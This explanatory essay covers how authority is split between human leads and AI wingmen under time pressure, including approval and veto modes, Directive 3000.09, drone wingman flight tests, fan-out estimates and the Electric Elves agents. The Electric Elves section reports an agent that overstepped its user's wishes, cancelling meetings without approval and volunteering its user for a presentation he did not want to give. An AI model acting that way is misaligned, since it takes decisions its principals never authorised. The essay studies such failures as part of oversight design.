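# Dividing authority between human leads and AI wingmen under time pressure

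## Authority, escalation and the time available for a decision

When a person commands machines that act partly on their own, someone has to settle beforehand who makes which decisions. The person, called the lead, is responsible for the task. Each AI teammate, called a wingman, may be a drone or a software agent. An escalation rule sets when a wingman must pass a decision to a human, how long it waits, and what it does if no answer comes. Engineers have worked on such arrangements since at least the 1970s, first for undersea robots, then for aircraft and cars. Deference means following the human's order, or waiting for one, instead of acting on the AI's own judgement. The hard cases are urgent decisions, because there may not be time to wait.

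In a hypothetical case, a pilot is surveying a flooded valley with two drone wingmen. One drone detects a flock of geese ahead and has six seconds to get clear. The only turn sharp enough leads into airspace where parachutists have been jumping. The pilot heard on the radio a minute ago whether the last jumper had landed, but the drone has no access to that information. The pilot is busy with the other drone, which is low on fuel. It would take about eight seconds for the pilot to take in a request and answer it, and for the drone to carry out the answer.

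### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

The pilot has authority over that turn, meaning the right to make the decision and have it carried out. Ability is separate from authority and includes the skill and means to see what is happening, choose a response and act. Time is one of those means. The pilot knows more about the parachutists than the drone does, but would need two more seconds to be able to decide.

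Control is different again. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, define it as enough influence over a situation that it develops or stays as the controlling agent prefers. By that definition, the pilot has no control over the drone's path during those six seconds, whatever the formal chain of command.

Some of the literature uses "authority" more narrowly. In the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, an automatic system has authority when the human operator cannot override it. The study separates this from autonomy, which is how much a system does after its initial instructions without further input from the operator. Two systems can therefore be equally autonomous but differ in authority. The study's example is the software that keeps an airliner within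 safe flight limits. On the Airbus A320, the crew could exceed those limits only by switching off certain flight computers, while the limits on the Boeing 777 were "soft" and the crew could override them.

Responsibility covers both a duty before an event and blame after it. If the drone flies into a parachutist, investigators will start with the pilot, who will truthfully reply that there was no time to decide. Flemisch and colleagues draw on a philosophical account under which it can still be fair to blame the pilot. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash at the moment it happens, but is still to blame for it because of the earlier choice to drink before driving. By the same reasoning, the blame for the drone's collision falls on whoever decided, before take-off, what the drone should do when it received no answer. That may be the pilot, but it may equally be a commander or an engineer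 whom the pilot has never met. In that case, the comparison with the drunk driver gives no reason to blame the pilot, who made no such earlier choice.

*Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) calls for consistency between capability, authority, control and responsibility. One reasonable reading is that people should be held responsible only for what they had the authority to decide, and should be given authority only over decisions they have the means to make. The pilot has the authority to decide about the turn but no time to use it, and a more alert pilot would have the same problem.

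### Approval mode, veto mode and full delegation

There are three basic ways to set authority over the turn in advance. In approval mode, the drone turns only after the pilot says yes. In veto mode, it turns unless the pilot says no in time. Under full delegation, the drone decides whether to turn, and the pilot finds out afterwards, if at all.

All three have a place on the best-known scale in the field, which comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Later authors have reprinted the scale many times with small changes of wording. The following is a paraphrase.

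| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does the whole job | Human decides |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Human decides |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | Human decides |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Human decides |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human agrees | Approval mode |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to object, then acts | Veto mode |
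| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Full delegation |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Full delegation |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it | Full delegation |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the human | Full delegation |

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, reproduce a grouping that counts levels 1 to 4 as no autonomy, 5 and 6 as partial and 7 to 10 as high. Most of the argument about leads and wingmen concerns the narrow step from 5 to 6, where the human lead's silence goes from blocking an action to permitting it.

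### What a single level leaves out

Calling a drone "level 5" doesn't fully describe its automation, because different functions can have different levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The drone over the valley finds the geese and works out the possible turns by itself, waits for a human to approve a turn, then flies it by itself.

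The functions an AI wingman takes over affect how well its human lead can step in. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US Air Force, concludes that AI that handles a whole function, from collecting data to acting on it, leaves people furthest "out of the loop". They lose track of events and take over badly when something goes wrong. AI that helps people understand events carries the least risk of this. Two leads whose wingmen both run in veto mode can therefore differ greatly in how well they can use the veto.

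A level of automation also doesn't specify who may change it. In adaptive automation the system changes the level, and in adaptable automation the human does. Adaptable automation has generally done better in the few studies comparing the two, according to the National Academies. Its drawback is that operators can become too busy to change the level.

Critics have called such scales unscientific, or complained that they treat humans and machines as interchangeable. Gao and colleagues report that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman considers the single line from manual to automatic dangerous, because it assumes that more automation must mean less human control. He prefers two separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. The National Academies side with the scales' defenders, who answer that levels need not be fixed, and that they give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing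 how people and machines can share a given function. That defence seems right as far as it goes, since a wingman's designer does have to choose whether it waits for human approval or acts unless vetoed. But level 6 gives the human "a restricted time" to object without specifying how long, so half a second and half an hour both qualify.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between noticing that a decision is needed and the last moment at which it can still help. Over the valley the clock starts when the drone's sensors pick up the geese, and it runs out when a completed turn would no longer clear them. Going through the lead spends that time in five steps, and the lead's decision can affect the outcome only if their sum fits:

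notice + understand + decide + transmit + execute ≤ time budget

The steps resemble those John Boyd, a former fighter pilot, used to describe combat: observe, orient, decide, act. Flemisch and colleagues suggest picturing a human and a machine as two loops of these steps running side by side, possibly at different speeds. Splitting the work between them adds the transmission step, because one decides and the other acts.

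*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) argues that people must detect an event and make sense of it before they can respond, so a display for fast work has to help them spot the pattern even faster. Designers are often tempted to speed up the response instead, with a bigger button or a faster link. The time needed to understand an event also varies. According to the National Academies, the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they must step in. A lead whose wingmen have made no errors all morning may therefore be slower to understand the one request that matters.

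Here is the pilot's path, with invented but plausible figures.

| Step | Seconds | Clock when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot notices the request | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pilot understands the situation | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Pilot decides | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Answer reaches the drone | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Drone completes the turn | 1.5 | 8.0 |

The turn takes a second and a half, so an answer has to arrive by 4.5 seconds. The pilot's arrives at 6.5.

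In approval mode, the drone therefore holds its course and hits the geese, even if the pilot was about to approve. A late approval could make things worse, because a drone that survived the collision and still obeyed would turn into the parachutists' airspace for no reason, so each approval needs an expiry time.

In veto mode the drone begins its turn at 4.5 seconds and finishes at 6. The pilot's veto arrives half a second later, when the drone is already in the parachutists' airspace. The pilot can now only override (cancel or replace an action while it is under way) and hope to bring the drone out before it hits anyone. The wait had no benefit, and under full delegation the drone would have turned at once and been clear of the geese after 1.5 seconds.

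Approval mode and veto mode have the same deadline for an answer and differ only in what the drone does if no answer arrives by then. Here an answer takes eight seconds to arrive and the drone can wait only six, so it always holds course in approval mode and always turns in veto mode. Whoever chose the mode therefore made the decision, perhaps months earlier, and the pilot's knowledge about the parachutists had no effect on it.

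The better standing order depends on the odds and the stakes. Suppose the same situation occurs a hundred times, holding course always destroys the drone, and the jumpers are safely down on ninety of those occasions. Approval mode loses all hundred drones, while veto mode loses none but sends ten of them through people hanging from parachutes. Approval mode is the better choice if one such flight is more than ten times as bad as a lost drone, and most people would say it is. Over an empty field, veto mode is the better choice.

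Gao and colleagues hold that even the most advanced AI agents should not have final decision-making authority, and that critical decisions belong with human operators. The National Academies allow that an AI may sometimes have to act in a human's place because time is too short, as in cybersecurity. The two positions are easier to reconcile if "final authority" can include a choice that a human made in advance. If the choice has to be made on the spot, a pilot with six seconds to decide is left with approval mode and loses the drone.

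People under time pressure do meet the deadline by skimping on understanding the situation. If that step takes one second instead of three, the whole path takes exactly six. The log will then show that a human approved the turn, though the human barely looked at it. Even a longer window can fail to give people real control. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* recounts that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, but their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they had too little training for so complex a system. Ten seconds is more than the pilot over the valley needs, but it did not help operators whose displays misled them, and a longer countdown would not by itself have corrected those displays.

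A second wingman adds delay. If both drones send a request at the same instant and the pilot handles them one at a time, the pilot cannot start on the second request until six seconds have passed, and that request's path takes fourteen seconds in total. Some systems act too fast for any human path to fit in the time available. Flemisch and colleagues cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which trading programs, together with other factors, drove a collapse at a pace no person could manage.

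The pilot's case had a simpler remedy. The pilot heard about the parachutists over the radio a minute before the geese appeared. If the pilot had passed this on to the drones then, with permission to use the airspace or an order to stay out, nobody would have needed to decide anything in the last six seconds.

How much can move forward in this way depends on the work. Air forces are developing drones that fly with a crewed fighter and take orders from its pilot, who must also fly their own aircraft. Automatic ground collision avoidance takes over a fighter's controls when the aircraft is about to hit terrain and it is too late to ask the pilot. In midair collision avoidance, a cockpit computer issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or adjust vertical speed, which can contradict what an air traffic controller has just told the crew. Controllers also use software that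 proposes ways to keep aircraft apart, and they may accept or reject its proposals. Software agents that write code or handle accounts can stop before a risky step and wait for a person, who may answer in seconds or, if asleep, hours later.

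## Dividing decisions in advance: fighter pilots and drone wingmen

A fighter pilot has little attention to spare for controlling other aircraft, so an air force that gives one pilot several drones must settle most of the drones' decisions before take-off. The US Air Force is trying to do this in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which develops jet drones to accompany crewed fighters. Aviation writers often call such drones "loyal wingmen".

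Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the Air Force has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 (prototype YFQ-42A) and Anduril's FQ-44 (prototype YFQ-44A). The drones should start to enter service around the end of the decade, and the Air Force plans to have at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots are expected to be the first to direct them from the air. The F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has no other crew member to share the work.

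### Who decides what

Suppose an F-22 is patrolling with two of these drones. The formation faces decisions ranging from avoiding a collision to using a weapon, and the time available to make them varies widely.

Flight safety decisions allow the least time. When a drone drifts towards the fighter, there may be only a second or two to correct it, and sending a decision through the pilot took eight seconds in the flooded-valley example. The drone's software therefore has to make this decision, whatever the formal chain of command. Crewed fighters already carry automatic ground collision avoidance for the same reason. The software may still do this badly. In earlier reporting that Trevithick links to, US Marines with a similar programme described keeping the drones from hitting the crewed aircraft they fly with as an unsolved challenge.

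Decisions about navigation and spacing can usually wait longer, so the pilot can take part. The Air Force has practised this with the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone. In one set of flights, an F-22 sent the drone orders for manoeuvres, waypoints and whole tasks over a tactical data link, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force pairs F-22 fighter with MQ-20 combat drone*. One task was a combat air patrol, in which an aircraft holds over an area ready to meet intruders. The pilot names the place or the job, and the drone's software works out the headings, speeds and turns.

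Tactical manoeuvre follows the same pattern, with more left to the software. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in October 2026 by issuing what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives", which the drone's software carried out. The Air Force likens the pilot to a quarterback, the American football player who calls a play and leaves teammates to run it. A quarterback can call a play in a few words because the team has rehearsed it. Similarly, an order such as "cover my left side" can be short only if somebody has already settled how close the drone may fly and whether it may leave the area to follow an intruder. If nobody has, the software's defaults apply, and the pilot may learn in the air what the order included.

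With every order, the pilot therefore trades time for control. A list of waypoints takes longer to enter than a broad directive but leaves the drone far less to decide. Military Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) describes pilots who delegate tactical tasks "while retaining command authority". In practice, the pilot keeps the right to set the task and to call it off. Whether the pilot can call it off in time depends on the time budget, as it did over the valley.

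People choose the targets and authorize the use of weapons. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer quoted by Trevithick, speaks of passing information to "the individual that's responsible for making lethal decisions". That individual could change during an operation, because the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to hand control of drones to one another. A drone could then send a request to one lead and be under another's control by the time the answer arrives. An escalation rule for such a drone has to specify what happens to a pending request at the handover and whether the previous lead's permissions still apply.

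| Decision | Who holds it | Public basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flight safety | Drone's software, from moment to moment | Inferred from the time available |
| Navigation and spacing | Pilot names the place or task; software flies it | F-22 flights with the MQ-20 |
| Tactical manoeuvre | Pilot gives a directive; software picks the manoeuvres | October 2026 flight with the YFQ-44A |
| Choice of target | A human operator, if the drone counts as a semi-autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 |
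| Permission to use a weapon | A human in the chain of command; software may time the shot | Directive 3000.09 and official statements |

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The last two rows of the table are based on the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers only armed systems, so it applies to a drone wingman carrying a missile but not to one carrying only sensors.

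The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. On a natural reading, a commander exercises judgement by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what, possibly hours before it acts.

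The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. A particular flight of enemy aircraft qualifies as a specific group, but "any aircraft of that model" is too broad. Software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator selects the targets. The operator can therefore decide early, when there is time, and leave the last few seconds to the machine.

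The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets with no further input once a person has activated it, even if an operator can override it. The weapon is "operator-supervised" if its design lets an operator step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition limits how long the operator can take, so a weapon that can do unacceptable damage in six seconds is not operator-supervised if its operator needs eight seconds to stop it.

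These classes only loosely resemble approval mode, full delegation and veto mode. An operator who selects a flight of four aircraft has approved up to four engagements at once. An operator-supervised weapon only has to remain stoppable, whereas a weapon in true veto mode would pause for an objection before acting.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before they enter service. For the second approval, the officials must verify, among other things, that the displays, training and tactics have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

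Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The 2023 edition extended this exemption to weapons that defend deployed drones, which could include a wingman protecting itself or another wingman. The exemption therefore applies in some of the situations where a human lead has the least time to judge.

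The directive also contains something close to an escalation rule. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. If the operator does not reply, the weapon must therefore stop, as in approval mode. The directive leaves the programme to decide when the weapon should request input, when it should stop, and how long it should wait for a reply.

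A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes further than this text, saying the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be true of past practice, but the directive does not require it, since it gives weapons that select their own targets a route into service. Outsiders can do little to check the practice, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

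A weapon's label may also reveal little about what its software can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons are technically able to act autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how people use them. A change in those rules could move authority from the lead to such a wingman without any change to the aircraft. News reports that call a drone flight "semi-autonomous" usually mean that software did much of the flying, which is separate from the directive's category.

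In *Defining Autonomy*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still apply the directive mainly to the drone or munition that delivers the force. The choice of target may instead come from a program that combines sensor feeds and assigns a drone to each target. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover that program too. Their case is strong for a formation of wingmen. If a program discards nine targets and gives the pilot one to approve, it has made most of the selection, and a review of the drone alone would miss this.

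Directive 3000.09 may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The update is to ensure the adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. No new edition appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 edition is the latest known text.

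Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order with concerns about a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or restricted commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed that wording, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive, though "appropriate" would remain as open to interpretation as before.

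### When the link fails

A broken radio link is the simplest case of a request that gets no answer, and it is likely in war because an opponent can jam the signal. Bondar and Mande write that most of today's military drones fall out of the sky or drift off course if someone cuts the link.

When a drone loses its communications link, it usually flies a routine that engineers loaded beforehand. It might hold over a set point and try to reconnect, then go home and land. Weapons need a separate rule, and the Pentagon used to have an explicit one. The first edition of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed or degraded, these weapons were not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

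The 2023 edition drops that sentence. Part of its effect survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which must still be "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. The new edition also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure whose likelihood and consequences designers must minimise. But the old rule specified what a drone must not do once it was cut off. Engineers must now work that out from general principles, and for a fully autonomous weapon the answer is left to the senior review.

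Even the old rule did not cover mistakes discovered after the link breaks. Suppose a pilot selects a flight of aircraft believed to be hostile, the link breaks, and ten seconds later the pilot learns that they are friendly. The drone still has permission to attack, and the pilot cannot withdraw it. An expiry time on each permission would help, for the same reason that a late approval over the valley needed one. The directive's requirement that engagements stay within an intended time and area could serve this purpose if the limits are tight.

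A worse problem with veto mode is that the drone treats silence as consent, so anyone who can jam the link can turn the veto into full delegation. To prevent this, the drone would have to check that the link works before treating silence as consent, and fall back on a safer default if it doesn't. How the FQ-42 and FQ-44 behave in this situation is not publicly known.

### Flight tests

Public evidence on how pilots direct these drones consists mostly of short announcements. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone over a Nevada range, a first for the Air Force's wingman effort, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The tablet worked with a computer module that makes it easier to add new software to the F-22, according to a company statement in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit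 In Mock Combat Mission*. Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the fighter, described single-seat aircraft commanding drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit". These manufacturers' descriptions of their own equipment show that the pilot's orders reached the drone, but they are weak evidence about how hard the pilot had to work.

The new drones took longer to reach that stage. Military Times reported in February 2026 that a YFQ-42A had followed commands for more than four hours, but its operator was on the ground. In April, a special unit of U.S. Air Force operators experimented with a YFQ-44A during an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California to develop tactics and procedures. Over the summer both types flew beside crewed fighters, but D'Urso notes that the fighters were not controlling them.

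The October 2026 flight combined the two strands, with a single F-22 pilot directing a single YFQ-44A through what the Air Force called dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) calls the flight a key milestone because F-22s will be the first aircraft to direct these drones from the air. The flight is good evidence that the drone's software can fly the aircraft from a broad order. But with only one drone, it could not test how a pilot handles competing requests from several wingmen, which determines how many wingmen a pilot can lead.

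A trial at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida came closer to that problem. In 2025 the Air Force announced that the crews of an F-16C and an F-15E had flown with two XQ-58A Valkyries, which are experimental jet drones, in an air-combat training scenario. The Air Force said the trial was meant to show crewed and semi-autonomous aircraft working together in real time, and reported that they could. The F-16C has one seat and the F-15E has two, so a comparison of the crews' workload could have shown how much a second person helps. The announcement didn't include that comparison or a count of late or mistaken orders.

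### Australia's MQ-28

Australia has tried another way of dividing the decisions. Its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, is also a jet drone designed to work with crewed aircraft. In December 2025 an MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile, and Boeing's account of the test shows who made each decision.

An operator on the ground first had charge of the MQ-28. After take-off, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a large radar aircraft, took custody and oversaw safety and the engagement. An F/A-18F fighter flew in formation with the MQ-28, tracked the target and shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its own position. It fired after the E-7A's crew authorised the engagement.

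The fighter crew, who were nearest to the drone, therefore supplied information but did not hold the authority to fire. The advantage is that the E-7A operator, who sits at a console while other people fly the aircraft, can give the drone far more attention than an F-22 pilot could. Earlier in 2025, one E-7A operator had directed two MQ-28s at once. The drawback is that the decision depends on more radio links and on someone else's view of the target. If the fighter crew notice something odd in the last seconds, they have to tell the E-7A operator, who has to understand it and then instruct the drone. The test was a planned shot at a target drone, so it could not show how often this relay would go wrong.

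The two approaches may converge. The American services also want to pass control of drones between operators, and Directive 3000.09 does not require the human who selects the target to be the nearest pilot.

### How many wingmen one lead can handle

Engineers call this number fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a simple way to estimate it for robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), using two measurements. Neglect time is how long a drone keeps working acceptably after the lead turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the lead then needs to get it working well again.

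fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of the pilot's attention. While the first drone works alone, the pilot has time to deal with four others at 10 seconds each. With the first drone, that makes five:

40 / 10 + 1 = 5

The calculation assumes that the drones take turns. When two requests coincide, as they could over the valley, one drone has to wait. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), added this waiting time to the denominator:

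fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits in the queue for an average of 10 seconds, the answer falls from five to three:

40 / (10 + 10) + 1 = 3

The lead is busy during those extra 10 seconds and could still reach all five drones eventually. But each drone would spend part of its time doing nothing useful or following an old order. The second formula accounts for that delay, so it gives a more cautious number.

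Besides waiting in a queue, a drone waits while the lead remembers what it was doing and when the lead has not noticed that it needs help. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, counting all of these waits cut the predicted number of drones one lead could control by up to 67 per cent, and failure to notice was the largest cause. The estimate dropped by 36 per cent even in veto mode, which should reduce waiting but still requires the lead to notice a problem before vetoing the wrong response to it.

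Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain measured performance directly in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and reassign them as the situation changed. Operators with 16 missiles did markedly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. The researchers proposed that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time, a threshold that may apply more widely.

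In an earlier study, *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2002), Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper asked 12 people to run one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, approval mode or veto mode. Performance was clearly better in approval mode than in the other two. So giving the drones more authority did not by itself make several of them easier to manage, at least with up to four drones and the software of that time.

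At the other extreme, *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), by Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker, describes field exercises in which one person supervised more than 100 small air and ground robots. The commander chose ready-made plays for groups of robots instead of steering each one. The commander's estimated workload often reached overload, though only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions still succeeded.

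A hundred robots and a dozen missiles are hard to compare, because how many machines one person can supervise depends heavily on what each machine needs from its lead. The operators in all these studies also had no aircraft of their own to fly.

By a rough calculation from the example above, each drone takes 10 seconds of every 50, or 20 per cent of the lead's time. Three drones take 60 per cent and four take 80 per cent, so the 70 per cent line allows three. If the lead is a fighter pilot whose own aircraft takes, say, 30 per cent of the time, that leaves 40 per cent for drones, which is enough for two.

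To lead more drones, the pilot must spend less time on each. If every interaction still takes 10 seconds, each drone has to work alone for longer:

| Drones per pilot | Share of the pilot's time for each | Neglect time each drone needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 40 seconds |
| 3 | 13% | 65 seconds |
| 5 | 8% | 115 seconds |
| 8 | 5% | 190 seconds |

These figures help in judging the ratios proposed for the American programme. Trevithick found published figures from 3:1 to 8:1, or three to eight drones per crewed fighter. The highest comes from reporting on technology from Lockheed Martin, which has an interest in showing that its fighters can lead many drones. He adds that it is "not entirely clear" how many drones the Air Force now expects one person to manage at once. The ratio does not settle this, because a ground operator or a radar aircraft might direct some of the drones.

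In January 2025 the Air Force believed that one pilot could control more drones than it had expected. This is consistent with the fan-out formula. If the drones can fly for three minutes on one broad directive, a pilot may well manage eight of them in a quiet period. That would be a big change from current wartime practice. Bondar and Mande estimate that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a small piloted drone takes three to six people for the one drone that hits the target.

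Cropsey was much less confident on 1 December 2026, when he warned at a conference on simulation and training that the Air Force risked "drowning people in the data" once it had connected all its systems. He said that the mental load on operators in general already overwhelmed them in real time, and that combat at speed and scale would have to be reduced to a relatively simple set of decisions.

He and the Air Force officials of 2025 may have been talking about different burdens. Fan-out counts the time a lead spends giving orders and answering requests, but not the time spent taking in what the drones report, and each extra wingman brings more sensors. A pilot could find eight drones easy to command and still miss a report that should have changed the orders.

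A pilot can keep up with five drones that each need 10 seconds of attention if their requests come one at a time. But if an enemy missile launch makes all five send requests at once, the last drone waits 40 seconds before the pilot starts on its request, and some decisions in a formation must be made in less than six seconds. A ratio of drones to pilots that is manageable on patrol can therefore be too high in combat. Wingmen that face such urgent decisions need authority to act, or a safe default, that does not depend on a response from the pilot.

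Cropsey's own remedy is a better interface, one that is like a phone in being simple to use despite its enormous internal complexity. He wants even the choice of what to shoot to be "largely intuitive" for the person in the fight. This is sensible for choosing a patrol area, but for choosing a target it is in tension with Directive 3000.09, which requires the interface to help operators make informed decisions. A display can be simple because somebody has worked out exactly what the pilot needs to see, or because the software has left out the detail that would have made the pilot hesitate, and the pilot may not be able to tell which. Cropsey also wants trial and error to happen in simulation first. Testers there can leave out such a detail on purpose and count how many pilots still approve the target.

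## Deciding when to ask, how long to wait and when to act

An AI wingman whose lead may not reply promptly needs a rule for when to ask, how long to wait and when to act alone. In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California tried several such rules in office software they used themselves. Their project, the Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group a software agent called Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was late, volunteered its user for presentations, and ordered lunch. It contacted people through a dialog box on their workstation, a Palm handheld computer or a mobile phone.

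### How the first rules failed

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew the answer and Friday had to guess, so it made sense for Friday to ask. But until the user replied, the other attendees didn't know whether to start.

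The first version of Friday learned from examples. Each time a decision came up, it recorded a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. From the answers, a standard machine-learning program built two sets of rules, one for what to do and one for when to ask. When the second set required Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer. When the user never replied, colleagues who had gone to the meeting place wasted their time.

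The researchers then added a timeout. If the user didn't reply within five minutes, Friday acted on its own. This worked better at first, but once the agents were running day and night, they made some serious mistakes. After one timeout, a Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday, which belonged to the researcher Milind Tambe, overgeneralized from its training examples and wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director. After another timeout, it volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

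In a separate failure, one Friday agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned about delays, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

The five-minute timeout caused trouble partly because it suited only some of the requests. The researchers later estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box in their office, an hour to answer on the Palm, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If replies arrive at random at a steady rate, as the researchers assumed, 63 per cent of office replies would arrive within five minutes, compared with 8 per cent of Palm replies and fewer than one in 500 replies about presentations. Friday was therefore almost certain to decide alone in the last two cases.

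### Four quantities and four strategies

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed timeout with a calculation based on four factors. The first is the expected quality of a decision, which depends on who makes it. It weights how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability, so an agent that is usually right can still score badly if its rare mistakes are disastrous. The second is the probability that the human will have answered by a given time. The third is the harm done by leaving the decision unmade until a given moment, such as colleagues wasting time in a meeting room. The fourth is the option of buying time, for example by postponing the meeting for 15 minutes, which has its own drawbacks.

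A transfer-of-control strategy is a plan, made in advance, for who gets to decide and in what order. The researchers write each strategy as a string of letters. In the version used here, H gives the decision to the human, A has the agent decide, and D gains more time for the decision.

| Strategy | What happens | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent decides at once | Full delegation |
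| H | The human decides, however long that takes | Approval mode with no expiry time |
| H(T)A | The human has until time T, then the agent decides | Veto mode, or approval mode with an expiry time |
| HDA | The human gets the decision, the agent buys more time, and the agent decides if there is still no answer | The same, with an extension |

Friday first followed H and then H(5)A, where T is 5 minutes. The third row covers both modes because they differ only in the agent's fallback at time T, so which mode the calculation favours depends on how good each fallback is.

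The expected utility of a strategy is the average value of its results, after subtracting the wait cost. For H(T)A it is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [QH(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [QA(T) − W(T)]

QH and QA are the qualities of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the wait cost. P(t) describes how likely the human is to answer at each moment t, and S(T) is the probability that the human hasn't answered by time T. The first half of the formula covers the cases in which the human answers in time. For each possible moment, it weights the quality of the human's decision, minus the wait cost so far, by how likely an answer is at that moment. The second half covers the remaining cases, in which the agent decides at time T and the whole wait cost up to then has built up.

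The strategy reduces to A when T is zero and to H when T is unlimited. The problem is to find the best T in between.

### The stopping rule

The best T is easy to find if the quality of each side's decision doesn't change with time and a human who hasn't answered yet has the same probability, r, of answering in any given second. An answer then takes 1/r seconds on average.

Suppose the agent has waited t seconds and has to choose between acting now and waiting one more second. The extra second brings a probability r of getting the human's decision in place of the agent's own, which is worth r times the difference in quality. It also adds a second's worth of wait cost. If W′(t) is the rate at which the wait cost is rising at that moment, the agent should keep waiting while

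r × (QH − QA) > W′(t)

and act when the two sides become equal.

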